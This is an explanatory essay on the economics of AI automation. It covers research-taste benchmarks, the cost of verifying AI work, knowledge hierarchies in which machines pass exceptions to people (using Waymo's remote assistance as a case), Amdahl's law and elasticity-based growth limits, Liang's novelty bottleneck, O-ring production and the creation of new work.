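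None of the models' 540 solutions and none of the experts' solutions contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts mostly combined known methods (72%) or tuned a standard one (20%). But the best experts were better than the models at recognizing when a gain was due to luck. They measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

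Models seem weaker at choosing research projects, though this is harder to measure. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The researchers' initial ratings agreed with their peers' only 53% of the time, and agreement improved after they discussed their ratings and dropped the less confident ones.

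In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. The benchmark rewards agreement with human researchers, so a model with better taste than theirs could also score low.

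### The cost of checking the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that AI agents that can plan, act and learn will take over more and more judgment, and they reject the assumption that people will keep it. In their view, AI can take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious, and growth then depends on how much of the output people can verify. They sort tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of checking the results.

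| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Machines can do it safely | Firms are tempted to use machines unchecked |
| **Hard to automate** | People do it, and others can check it | People rely on skill that nobody can easily check |

Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour takes three hours to write a report and one hour to check somebody else's. If AI writes the report for free and the expert checks it, the employer still pays a third of the original cost. Making the AI faster won't reduce that cost further. Checking only one report in ten would cut the average cost to $10, but would let through most of the errors in the other nine.

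Catalini and colleagues predict that competition will push firms to skip the checks. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because machines will do the junior work that turns people into experts. They think experts will find it rational to record what they know and so help to replace themselves, whereas the concern in the earlier theory was that workers would sabotage the training of their replacements.

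Catalini and colleagues assume that verification stays tied to human time, which is already untrue in some fields. Computers have checked mathematical proofs far too long for any person to check line by line. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but this is much less of a problem for a program that tests each logical step. No similar program can check a plan to reorganize a department.

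Employers also accept a lot of human work that they can't verify. A company rarely redoes its lawyer's analysis, and relies instead on the lawyer's record and its ability to sue over negligent advice. Catalini and colleagues suggest that businesses could similarly insure the results of AI work. The cost of checking may slow automation considerably, but it does not show that people are better at the work.

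### A limit, a stage or a choice about authority

For weighing outcomes, the division between prediction and judgment looks temporary. In 2018 the three economists called judgment uniquely human only "at the moment", and in their account of overrides they explained how machines could acquire it. Models can already learn recurring trade-offs from recorded choices. How well they handle new trade-offs depends on how well they retain information about an employer's priorities and reason from it. The human advantage in research taste also looks temporary, at least where a clear score exists.

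Setting goals is partly a question of who has the right to decide. Even if a model could predict exactly what a bank's owners would choose, or suggest something better, the owners could still insist on choosing for themselves. A patient deciding between a longer life and a more comfortable one has the same right, however good the doctor's software is. Decisions about goals take up few working hours, so reserving them for people would leave most work open to automation, but requiring a person to weigh the outcomes in every case would leave much less.

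People may also lose practical control of decisions that are formally theirs. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2018 model, a person's judgment gets worse as they monitor more kinds of decision, so they concentrate on the ones where judgment matters most and let the machine settle the others, including some they would have decided better. If a manager can properly review 50 of the 1,000 decisions a system makes each day, the system has what the economists call "real authority" over the other 950. A law requiring a person to approve every loan might preserve jobs without changing this if the approvers had no time to examine the loans.

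## Passing exceptions from machines to people

A manager who can review only 50 of a system's 1,000 daily decisions is most useful reviewing the ones the system can't handle. Organizations have long used scarce ability this way. A junior bookkeeper handles ordinary invoices and takes the strange ones to a senior colleague. The strange invoices are exceptions, which are cases that the usual handler can't resolve and passes to someone else. If machines passed their exceptions to people, the machines could do most of the work using trained skill, and a few people would supply the fluid intelligence.

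### Knowledge hierarchies

The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in 2000. In his model, workers solve the common problems and pass the rest to more knowledgeable people, who spend no time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Suppose the workers in an office pass up 5% of their cases, and an expert needs four times as long for each as a worker spends on an ordinary case. Each worker then takes up 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 of an expert's time, so one expert can support five workers. In general, the number of workers per expert is

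n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z)),

where z is the share of cases a worker can solve and h is the expert's time per exception, measured against the worker's time per case.

If machines replaced the five workers and passed the same cases to the expert, the office would need one person instead of six. Further training might cut the exceptions to 1% of cases, and one expert could then support 25 machines, each doing one worker's job. But training removes the easier exceptions first. If the remaining ones take 20 times as long as an ordinary case, one expert can still support only five machines.

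### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to Garicano's model. Each person can solve some share of problems, and every AI agent can solve the same share as every other. Computing is plentiful compared with people's time. Helping with a problem takes less time than working on it, so h is below 1.

The first case is autonomous AI, which can do the work itself as well as give advice. If it knows only as much as today's workers, it takes over routine work and the best experts switch to supporting it. Some workers move up to handle exceptions, while those who stay in routine work get help from less knowledgeable people than before. If the AI knows as much as today's experts, it becomes a cheap adviser to the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest experts return to routine work.

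The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. Suppose the AI solves 90% of problems and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one alone. One expert can then support 20 AI agents. An expert who can solve 98% of problems adds 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 solved problems this way, compared with 0.98 in the same time working alone, and earns correspondingly more. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose, and the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

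When AI can only advise, every problem still needs a person to work on it. The least knowledgeable people gain most because they get expert help without competing with machines. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused. The customer-support assistant that helped novices most only gave advice. As evidence of the pattern under autonomous AI, Ide and Talamàs cite a fall in advertisements for low-knowledge office jobs after ChatGPT's release and Toner-Rodgers's discredited study of scientists.

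The model ranks all knowledge on one scale, so a person with more knowledge than the AI can solve every problem the AI can, and more. Real AI systems have a different mix of strengths from people. One may recognize scurvy but lack information about how a small firm files its receipts. Its exceptions may therefore be easy for the firm's clerk, and the people who help need not be rare experts. Helpers would then be easier to find but would earn less than the model predicts.

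### Routine workers and geniuses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, distinguish workers by how they reach an answer. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, much as crystallized skill does. Geniuses work out a new answer, at a cost that rises with the question's distance from what is known. If that distance is d, the value of each answer is

routine worker: 1 − d ÷ q, or zero if d is greater than q

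genius: 1 − η × d<sup>2</sup>,

where q is the distance at which routine workers should stop answering and η measures how costly new knowledge is to create. AI geniuses have the same formula with an η that is at least as high. The table uses q = 0.25, with an η of 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI.

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
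| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Without AI, a manager with few geniuses should first assign them questions at a distance of about 0.25, where they add 0.88. They would add only 0.50 on the most novel questions and 0.38 on questions that routine workers answer fairly well.

AI geniuses, which the model assumes are available in unlimited numbers, change this allocation. In the short run, routine workers keep answering the same questions, AI takes over many of the human geniuses' questions and answers some that nobody answered before, and human geniuses move to more novel questions, where their lead over AI is largest. In the long run, the manager can reassign everything, and AI replaces routine workers completely if its η is at most 1 ÷ q<sup>2</sup>, which is 16 in this example. AI would therefore replace every routine worker even if creating new knowledge were eight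 times as hard for it as for human geniuses. But the model leaves out wages and the price of computing, which could make routine workers the cheaper choice for easy questions.

An AI genius in the model has, by assumption, something close to fluid intelligence. To represent AI that has only trained skill, we can treat the machine as the routine worker. The result for scarce human geniuses then suggests that people should concentrate on cases just beyond the machine's range. In the model, a genius's answer has no further use once the question is settled, but a developer could extend the machine's range by adding each answer to its training data.

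In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a published comment on the paper, Garicano (2025) replies that the fate of routine workers depends on what remains scarce. If computing is scarce compared with the problems worth solving, people keep their value because their work saves computing. If problems are scarce compared with computing and AI is autonomous, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the others handle its exceptions. If each task still needs a person, nobody becomes unemployed, but wages move closer together.

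Garicano gives radiology as an example of the last case. AI models beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet radiologists' pay and the demand for them have reached record highs. Legal liability and the variation among real cases keep a person involved in each one.

He adds that entrepreneurs can create more problems for AI to solve by turning a vague need into a clear task with the right data and a way to check the result. If AI has an 80% chance of completing a task worth $100, preparing the task is profitable on average if the preparation costs $30 but not if it costs $90. That preparation may require someone to make sense of an unfamiliar situation.

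### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis already combine trained skill with human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, so each agent supports fewer active cars than that. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by August.

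When a situation is ambiguous, a Waymo car sends a request to a human agent, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software checks the suggestion and can reject it. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A senior team deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo described this process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey and reported that agents answer in seconds on average and that the cars resolve most requests before an agent replies.

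*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene. California's regulator has since published figures for Waymo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, during 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles of driving. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

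At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drove four million miles a week in February, would make about 19,600 stops a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each would deal with a stop about every 36 minutes. The estimate combines figures from different months and places, and agents have other duties, such as checking whether a car is clean. Still, the estimate suggests that one agent could support many more than 43 cars on an ordinary day.

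The arrangement works well on such days. Hubbard counts 201 collisions of any severity in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The need for help did not fall, however. Waymo had predicted in its letter that improvements would keep reducing requests per mile, but the rate of stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

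Waymo has had more trouble with unusual events. On 4 July more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As they left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and delayed some people for more than three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one car caught fire. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says the cars keep encountering situations they have "no script to handle" as the service spreads to 15 American cities.

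Road construction caused a longer disruption. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* describes how Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones and suspended freeway trips. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July, more than two months later. They all had the same weakness, as copies of any one model do.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar case

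A machine can pass a case to a person only if it can detect that it is likely to fail. Economic models usually assume this ability. Workers in Garicano's hierarchy know when they have failed to solve a problem, and the manager in *Genius on Demand* knows how far each question is from existing knowledge. The Go program KataGo usually rated itself the likely winner of games it was about to lose, so its estimates would not have triggered a request for help.

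Software can compare a new case with recorded ones and flag large differences, but an important difference may be small. An invoice may look exactly like last month's even though the supplier has since gone out of business. More cautious software catches more of these cases but also sends experts many familiar ones. The table shows three hypothetical settings for 10,000 cases, of which 200 are unfamiliar. The last column assumes that an expert spends four times as long on each flagged case as a worker would on an ordinary one.

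| Unfamiliar cases flagged | Familiar cases flagged | Cases sent to experts | Unfamiliar cases missed | Machines per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 198 | 100 | 12.6 |
| 90% | 5% | 670 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 20% | 2,158 | 2 | 1.2 |

At the most cautious setting, an expert supports barely more than one machine, so most of the labour saving disappears. False alarms would matter less if experts could dismiss them quickly. Waymo accepts many false alarms because its agents can answer quickly, so its cars may request advice even when they could proceed confidently.

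Recognizing an unfamiliar case is often easier than solving it. A bookkeeping program can detect that a payment matches no order even if it can't determine why. Trained skill may therefore be enough to detect many exceptions, but not those that closely resemble ordinary cases.

### Time to respond

Exceptions also have to wait for a person to respond. Waymo says in its letter that its cars' requests for help are not designed to help avoid collisions, because a crash can happen before anyone answers. The car has to handle every emergency with the skill it already has. If help doesn't arrive, the usual fallback is to stop somewhere safe. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives the example of pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

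Stopping is a poor fallback when the stopped car gets in the way. The Next Web reports that the US road safety regulator found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Pilots like Sullenberger cannot stop at all. A bookkeeping program can usually set a strange payment aside until the next morning, so passing exceptions to people suits much office work better than it suits driving.

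Average workloads also don't show what happens when many machines need help at once. Suppose ten agents support 1,000 cars and spend three minutes on each request. In an ordinary hour, 60 requests take up less than a third of their time. If a fireworks display leaves 400 cars needing help at the same time, the agents need two hours to answer them all. A thousand human drivers would each have worked out what to do on their own. An employer who replaces them with ten agents loses that reserve of fluid intelligence, and may not notice until an unusual event affects the whole fleet.

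Remote assistants who answer quickly can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. People who see a situation for a few seconds, and only through a machine's cameras, may understand it less well than a driver at the scene.

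### Training the experts

Catalini and colleagues raise the risk that machines will do the work that trains experts. Ide and Talamàs leave this risk out of their model because they treat people's knowledge as fixed, but they cite a finding that junior investment-banking analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI does tasks that once brought them together. Garicano notes that, in payroll data, early-career employment is falling in jobs more exposed to AI.

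Employers could pay beginners to learn even when machines do the work more cheaply. For example, an industry with 100 experts who each stay for 30 years needs about 3.3 new ones a year. If training takes ten years and half the trainees finish, the industry must keep about 67 trainees. At $60,000 each, they cost about $4 million a year, compared with the $30 million the industry used to pay its 500 workers.

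The industry as a whole can easily afford this, but each firm would save money by training nobody and hiring experts from its competitors. If every firm did so, the shortage of experts might not appear for years, because the existing ones would still be working. Firms might have to share the cost of training or make trainees stay long enough to repay it.

Trainees may also learn less if machines leave them only the strange cases, because people often recognize a strange case by knowing what an ordinary one looks like. Simulated work could give them some experience of ordinary cases. Waymo's agents must hold driving licences, so they learned to judge traffic by driving. If people who grow up with robotaxis never learn to drive, the company will also have to teach its agents to judge traffic.

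## How far the remaining novel work limits economic growth

Suppose machines take over everything in an office except the unfamiliar cases, which make up 5% of the staff's hours. People still have to do that 5%, and however fast the machines are, the office can't finish before they do. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers that divide a calculation among many processors. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes N times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

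1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N).

The office's overall speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ s, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If s is 5%, machines ten times as fast as people make the office 6.9 times as fast, and infinitely fast machines make it 20 times as fast. If s is 30%, the same machines make it only 2.7 and 3.3 times as fast, so making the machines faster soon adds little.

### From one office to the whole economy

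Amdahl's law assumes that every finished product needs the same amount of novel work as before. An economy has more freedom, because firms and customers can use more of whatever has become cheap. Economists often represent this by combining automated work, A, and human-only work, H, into total output, Y. All three are multiples of today's amounts:

Y = ((1 − s) × A<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> + s × H<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>.

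Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ A + s ÷ H).

If automated work becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output is H ÷ s. With s at 5% and H, the human effort on novel work, at today's level, output rises 20-fold. If the people who did the other 95% of the work all move to novel work, H also rises 20-fold, and output rises 400-fold. With s at 30%, output rises 3.3-fold if H stays the same and 11-fold if everyone moves to novel work.

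Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general results in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Unlimited automation multiplies output by (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)) if human effort on the remaining tasks is fixed, and by (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)) if all workers move to those tasks.

| Elasticity | 5% novel, effort fixed | 5% novel, all workers move | 30% novel, effort fixed | 30% novel, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
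| 0 | no gain | 20 times | no gain | 3.3 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times | 1.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 2/3 | 400 times | 8,000 times | 11 times | 37 times |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero, routine and novel work are like left and right shoes, and an unlimited supply of left shoes is useless without more right ones. If workers can move between the two kinds of work, this case gives Amdahl's law again. At higher elasticities, abundant routine work can partly replace novel work. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans and monitoring might catch more illnesses early and face fewer difficult decisions. As σ approaches 1, the exponents grow without limit, so a small error in σ causes a very large error in the result.

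Economists do not know σ well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds because the estimates include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67, and it considers a range from 0 to 0.83. With 5% novel work and fixed effort, there is no gain at the bottom of that range and a gain of more than two million times at the top. None of these estimates compares routine work with novel work.

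How well displaced workers can move into novel work matters almost as much. A clerk can't take over a surgeon's unusual cases without years of training, even though everyone has some fluid intelligence. If displaced workers were a quarter as productive at novel work as the people already doing it, the 20-fold gain would rise to 115-fold instead of 400-fold. If they moved into zero-sum work, such as fighting more lawsuits, they would add almost nothing to output.

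### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct AI agents. A task consists of E small decisions. The person has to tell the agent what they want, check its output, correct its mistakes and divide the task into manageable pieces. Novelty, ν, is the share of decisions for which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The total human effort is

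(ν + v + c + d) × E,

where v, c and d are the average effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Twice the task therefore takes twice the effort. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms are zero.

The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang describes what would happen if each were false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
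|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One instruction can settle many decisions |
| Every decision is either novel or routine | Novelty is a matter of degree, but effort still grows with the task |
| Checking means inspecting the output | Automatic tests can do much of the checking |
| People know in advance what they want | They must react to drafts, which adds effort |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The need for instructions can grow much more slowly than the task |

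Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. In the results below, working without an agent would take about 1 unit of effort per decision.

| Agent | Novel decisions | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 0.38 |
| Standard | 30% | 0.84 |
| Standard | 80% | 1.99 |
| More capable | 30% | 0.36 |

Effort grew in proportion to the size of the task in every case. With 80% novelty, using the agent took twice as much effort as working without it. Liang offers this as an explanation for an early-2025 experiment by METR, in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. The tools have improved so much since then that the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

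The simulation cannot test whether effort stays proportional to the number of decisions, because its results follow from its inputs. In the second row, giving instructions takes 0.3 units of effort per decision and checking takes 0.05. The agent gets 24.5% of decisions wrong, and each correction takes 2 units, so the expected total per decision is 0.3 + 0.05 + (0.245 × 2) = 0.84. Every decision takes the same expected effort, so 5,000 decisions must take 100 times as much as 50. Liang acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

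The result would not hold if the agent learned during the task. Suppose the chance that the agent needs guidance is 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 instructions on average, and a task of 10,000 would need fewer than 10. Liang thinks such learning is the most likely way for the framework to fail, and wrote in March 2026 that no current system showed it. But Patel found, when he edited text with models, that they do learn something within a session.

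The effort of checking need not grow with the task either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then checks only the report. Checking such a sequence, called a chain, takes the same effort however many steps it has. If AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, checking three steps separately takes 3.2 checks on average, including repeats after failures, while checking only the end of the chain takes 1.2. This works only if the report reveals the earlier mistakes. Chains also have a maximum useful length, because at that success rate a chain of 100 steps would succeed only 0.6% of the time.

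Even if effort stays proportional to the task, the effort per decision could become very small. Liang points out that reducing it from 1 to 0.1 would raise productivity tenfold. He also uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a sequence of insights that nobody can speed up, progress becomes at most ten times as fast.

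Liang's "novelty" differs from the kind that requires fluid intelligence. Even a brilliant designer can't know whether a new client prefers green or blue. The choice counts as novel in Liang's model, but the designer only has to ask. A request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, on the other hand, is unambiguous, although the proof would take new ideas. Liang's framework counts such work as needing almost no human effort because a computer can check the result. An AI with far more fluid intelligence might guess people's wishes better, but it would still have to ask about many of them. The framework therefore measures the effort of communicating with AI more than AI's ability to solve new problems.

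### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit output because little else can replace them. Part of their evidence comes from computers. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the dot-com boom. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it as it became cheap.

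By the same reasoning, automating only part of the economy would produce small gains. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work done by people accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

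That second figure assumes that the displaced workers, who earned half of all wages, produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small for such an extreme degree of automation.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when machines help to produce new ideas, which improve the machines further. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

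A permanent bottleneck therefore prevents endless growth, but output could rise greatly first. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by Jones, notes that average American income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes about 150 years. If automation delivered it in 30 years, growth would average 10.5% a year, which would easily count as transformative. A 3.3-fold increase over 30 years would require growth of 4.1% a year, about twice the historical rate.

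The gains come late, however. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed effort on the remaining work, automating the first half of all work doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 90% to 95%. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. An economy could automate much of its work and see little extra growth for years.

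Several critics object that these models give too little weight to the incentive to remove bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks at once, whereas inventors would concentrate on the scarce tasks because those would be most valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models something similar for training data. When tasks can't easily replace each other, capital flows towards tasks with little data, and machines eventually take over every task. Developers can therefore profit by extending training coverage to the work that causes a bottleneck. Extending coverage helps with work that is rare but recurs, and much less with work that is different every time.

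Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity matters little once people no longer do the scarce tasks. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The disagreement is mostly about when general-purpose robots will match human workers. Bayesian Investor expects this to happen around 2030.

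### When one poor step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model of production, named after the rubber rocket seals that stiffened in cold weather and led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product. If a machine does each of ten steps to 95% of the best possible quality, the product reaches only about 60%. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

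Unfamiliar steps matter more than their share of the hours suggests, because doing one step badly lowers the value of all the others. An accountant who closes the books perfectly but misunderstands an unusual merger has produced useless accounts. A firm might therefore keep a person for the whole job, even if a machine could do nine of its ten steps.

But automation can improve how well people do the tasks they keep. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can prepare a more careful strategy. Automating one task therefore changes the benefit of automating the next, and firms may adopt several tools at once after years of adopting none.

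Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects this to Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job", so all workers move to the remaining work. Gans notes that this depends on demand, because customers might not want ten times as much legal strategy, even at a lower price. Firms would then employ fewer lawyers, and the others would have to find other work before they could raise output elsewhere.

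### Bottlenecks that are not novel

The work that limits growth may be physical and familiar rather than novel. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a body or someone's presence. They argue that extra intelligence adds less and less to output when physical capacity grows slowly. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare this to a baseball batter with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss balls that were out of reach.

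Institutions can also be bottlenecks. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* points out that if AI multiplied the number of promising drugs by ten, the speed of regulatory approval would become the limit.

These bottlenecks affect how much fluid intelligence would add to output. Suppose novel work makes up 5% of the economy and familiar work that machines can't yet do, mostly physical, makes up 35%. At an elasticity of 0.5, with human effort fixed, unlimited automation of the other 60% raises output 2.5-fold. Using machines with fluid intelligence to automate the novel 5% as well would raise this only to 2.9-fold. If robots had already taken over the physical work, the novel 5% would be the only remaining limit, and automating it would raise output far more. Someone who expects robots to improve slowly should therefore expect fluid intelligence to matter less for near-term growth. The rapid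 progress of language models at controlling robots weakens the case for expecting slow improvement.

Compute can be scarce too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power in AI research. In the version of its model that accounts for the growing size of experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, meaning they can hardly replace it at all. If that version is right, automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, however much fluid intelligence they had. Other versions give much more optimistic results, so data on four companies seems too limited to settle the matter.

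### Redesigning work to remove novelty

Firms can reduce their share of novel work. Supermarket cashiers once had to recognize products and know their prices. After manufacturers printed a standard code on each package, a simple scanner could do this instead. An accounting office could likewise require suppliers to use one invoice template. If that cut novel work from 5% to 1%, the limit on output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 20-fold to 100-fold. Liang similarly advises software teams to write down their conventions and prepare automatic tests before they hand work to an agent.

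Firms can also rearrange the order of work so that machines do several steps in a row. Demirer and colleagues contrast lectures with tutoring. A lecturer can hand all the preparation to AI and check the result once, but a tutor prepares explanations between exchanges with the student, so there is no long sequence to hand over. They tested whether the order of steps matters by matching the tasks in O*NET with records of how people use Anthropic's models. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people did more of those tasks where they were scattered through the work. AI was also more likely to do the same kind of step when it did the steps around it. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the evidence depends on how accurate that order was.

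Redesign can take a long time. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk by Arvind Narayanan, describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. Factories took about 40 years to develop layouts that made good use of electricity. AI may help firms reorganize faster, but they still have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and persuade customers to accept standard products.

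Narayanan argues that automating part of a job can increase the work that remains. In software, he estimates, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If AI sped up only the coding, Amdahl's law would limit the overall gain to 50%. Narayanan expects faster coding to leave people with more deciding and maintaining to do. But much of that work is familiar, so better training could let AI automate it without fluid intelligence.

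Customers also pay for some of the novelty. A law firm can standardize its leases, but a client with an unprecedented dispute does not want a standard argument. Redesigning work removes novelty caused by untidy procedures more easily than novelty in the problem itself.

### New work

Even if machines learned every job that exists today, the economy would keep creating new ones. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues compared the job titles in successive US census indexes and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. The new titles include mental-health counsellor and wind turbine technician. A new title does not always mean a new task, since people gave each other advice before counselling was a job. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives writing prompts and producing synthetic training data as newer examples of tasks that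 AI created.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that new tasks replace some of the work that machines take away, because people are better at the new tasks at first. This account fits trained systems well, because a new task has no records to train on, so people have to do it until they have produced enough records. How much work this leaves for people depends on how long machines take to catch up.

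As a rough estimate from the census figures, about 1.2% of employment moved into new titles each year from 1940 to 2018, if new titles displaced old ones at a steady rate. The table shows the results if this rate continues, machines do all the older work, and they learn every new job after the same delay. The limit on output is again calculated with an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed human effort.

| Delay before machines learn new work | Work left to people | Limit on output |
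|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 21% | 4.8 times |
| 5 years | 5.7% | 18 times |
| 1 year | 1.2% | 86 times |

Under these assumptions, a system that needed five years of records before it could take over a new job would leave people only about one working hour in 18. AI might speed up the creation of new work, which would increase that share. But new tasks don't necessarily make the economy richer. Jones and Tonetti observe that when tasks can't easily replace each other, adding another essential one can reduce output, as might happen if a law required a new kind of audit for every automated decision. In their model, inventions provide new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling the soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

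Machines would no longer lag behind people on new work if they learned it as quickly and at no greater cost. A displaced worker could retrain, but a machine would be ready for the new job at least as soon. Some people therefore argue that humans will run out of new work only when AI surpasses them in fluid intelligence. Until then, machines need examples that people must first produce, so each new kind of work gives people a temporary advantage.

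The argument is right to focus on whether machines or people learn new work first, but it overstates what machines need to be first. People also take time to learn new work. A wind turbine technician, for example, may need two years of training. If developers foresaw a new job like this, they could simulate it and train a model before the first technician qualified. If they could not foresee it, who learned it first would depend on fluid intelligence. Even if a machine learned faster than everyone else, people would still do the work that customers want a person to do or that the law requires a person to do.

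## Scores on novel puzzles compared with results on real work

How quickly a machine can master something unfamiliar partly determines whether machines or people learn new work first. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures this with 135 small computer games without instructions. In September, a model learned nearly every level it played in fewer moves than a typical person. The same model still fails at most of the professional work researchers have given it.

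### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to try things, watch what changes, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

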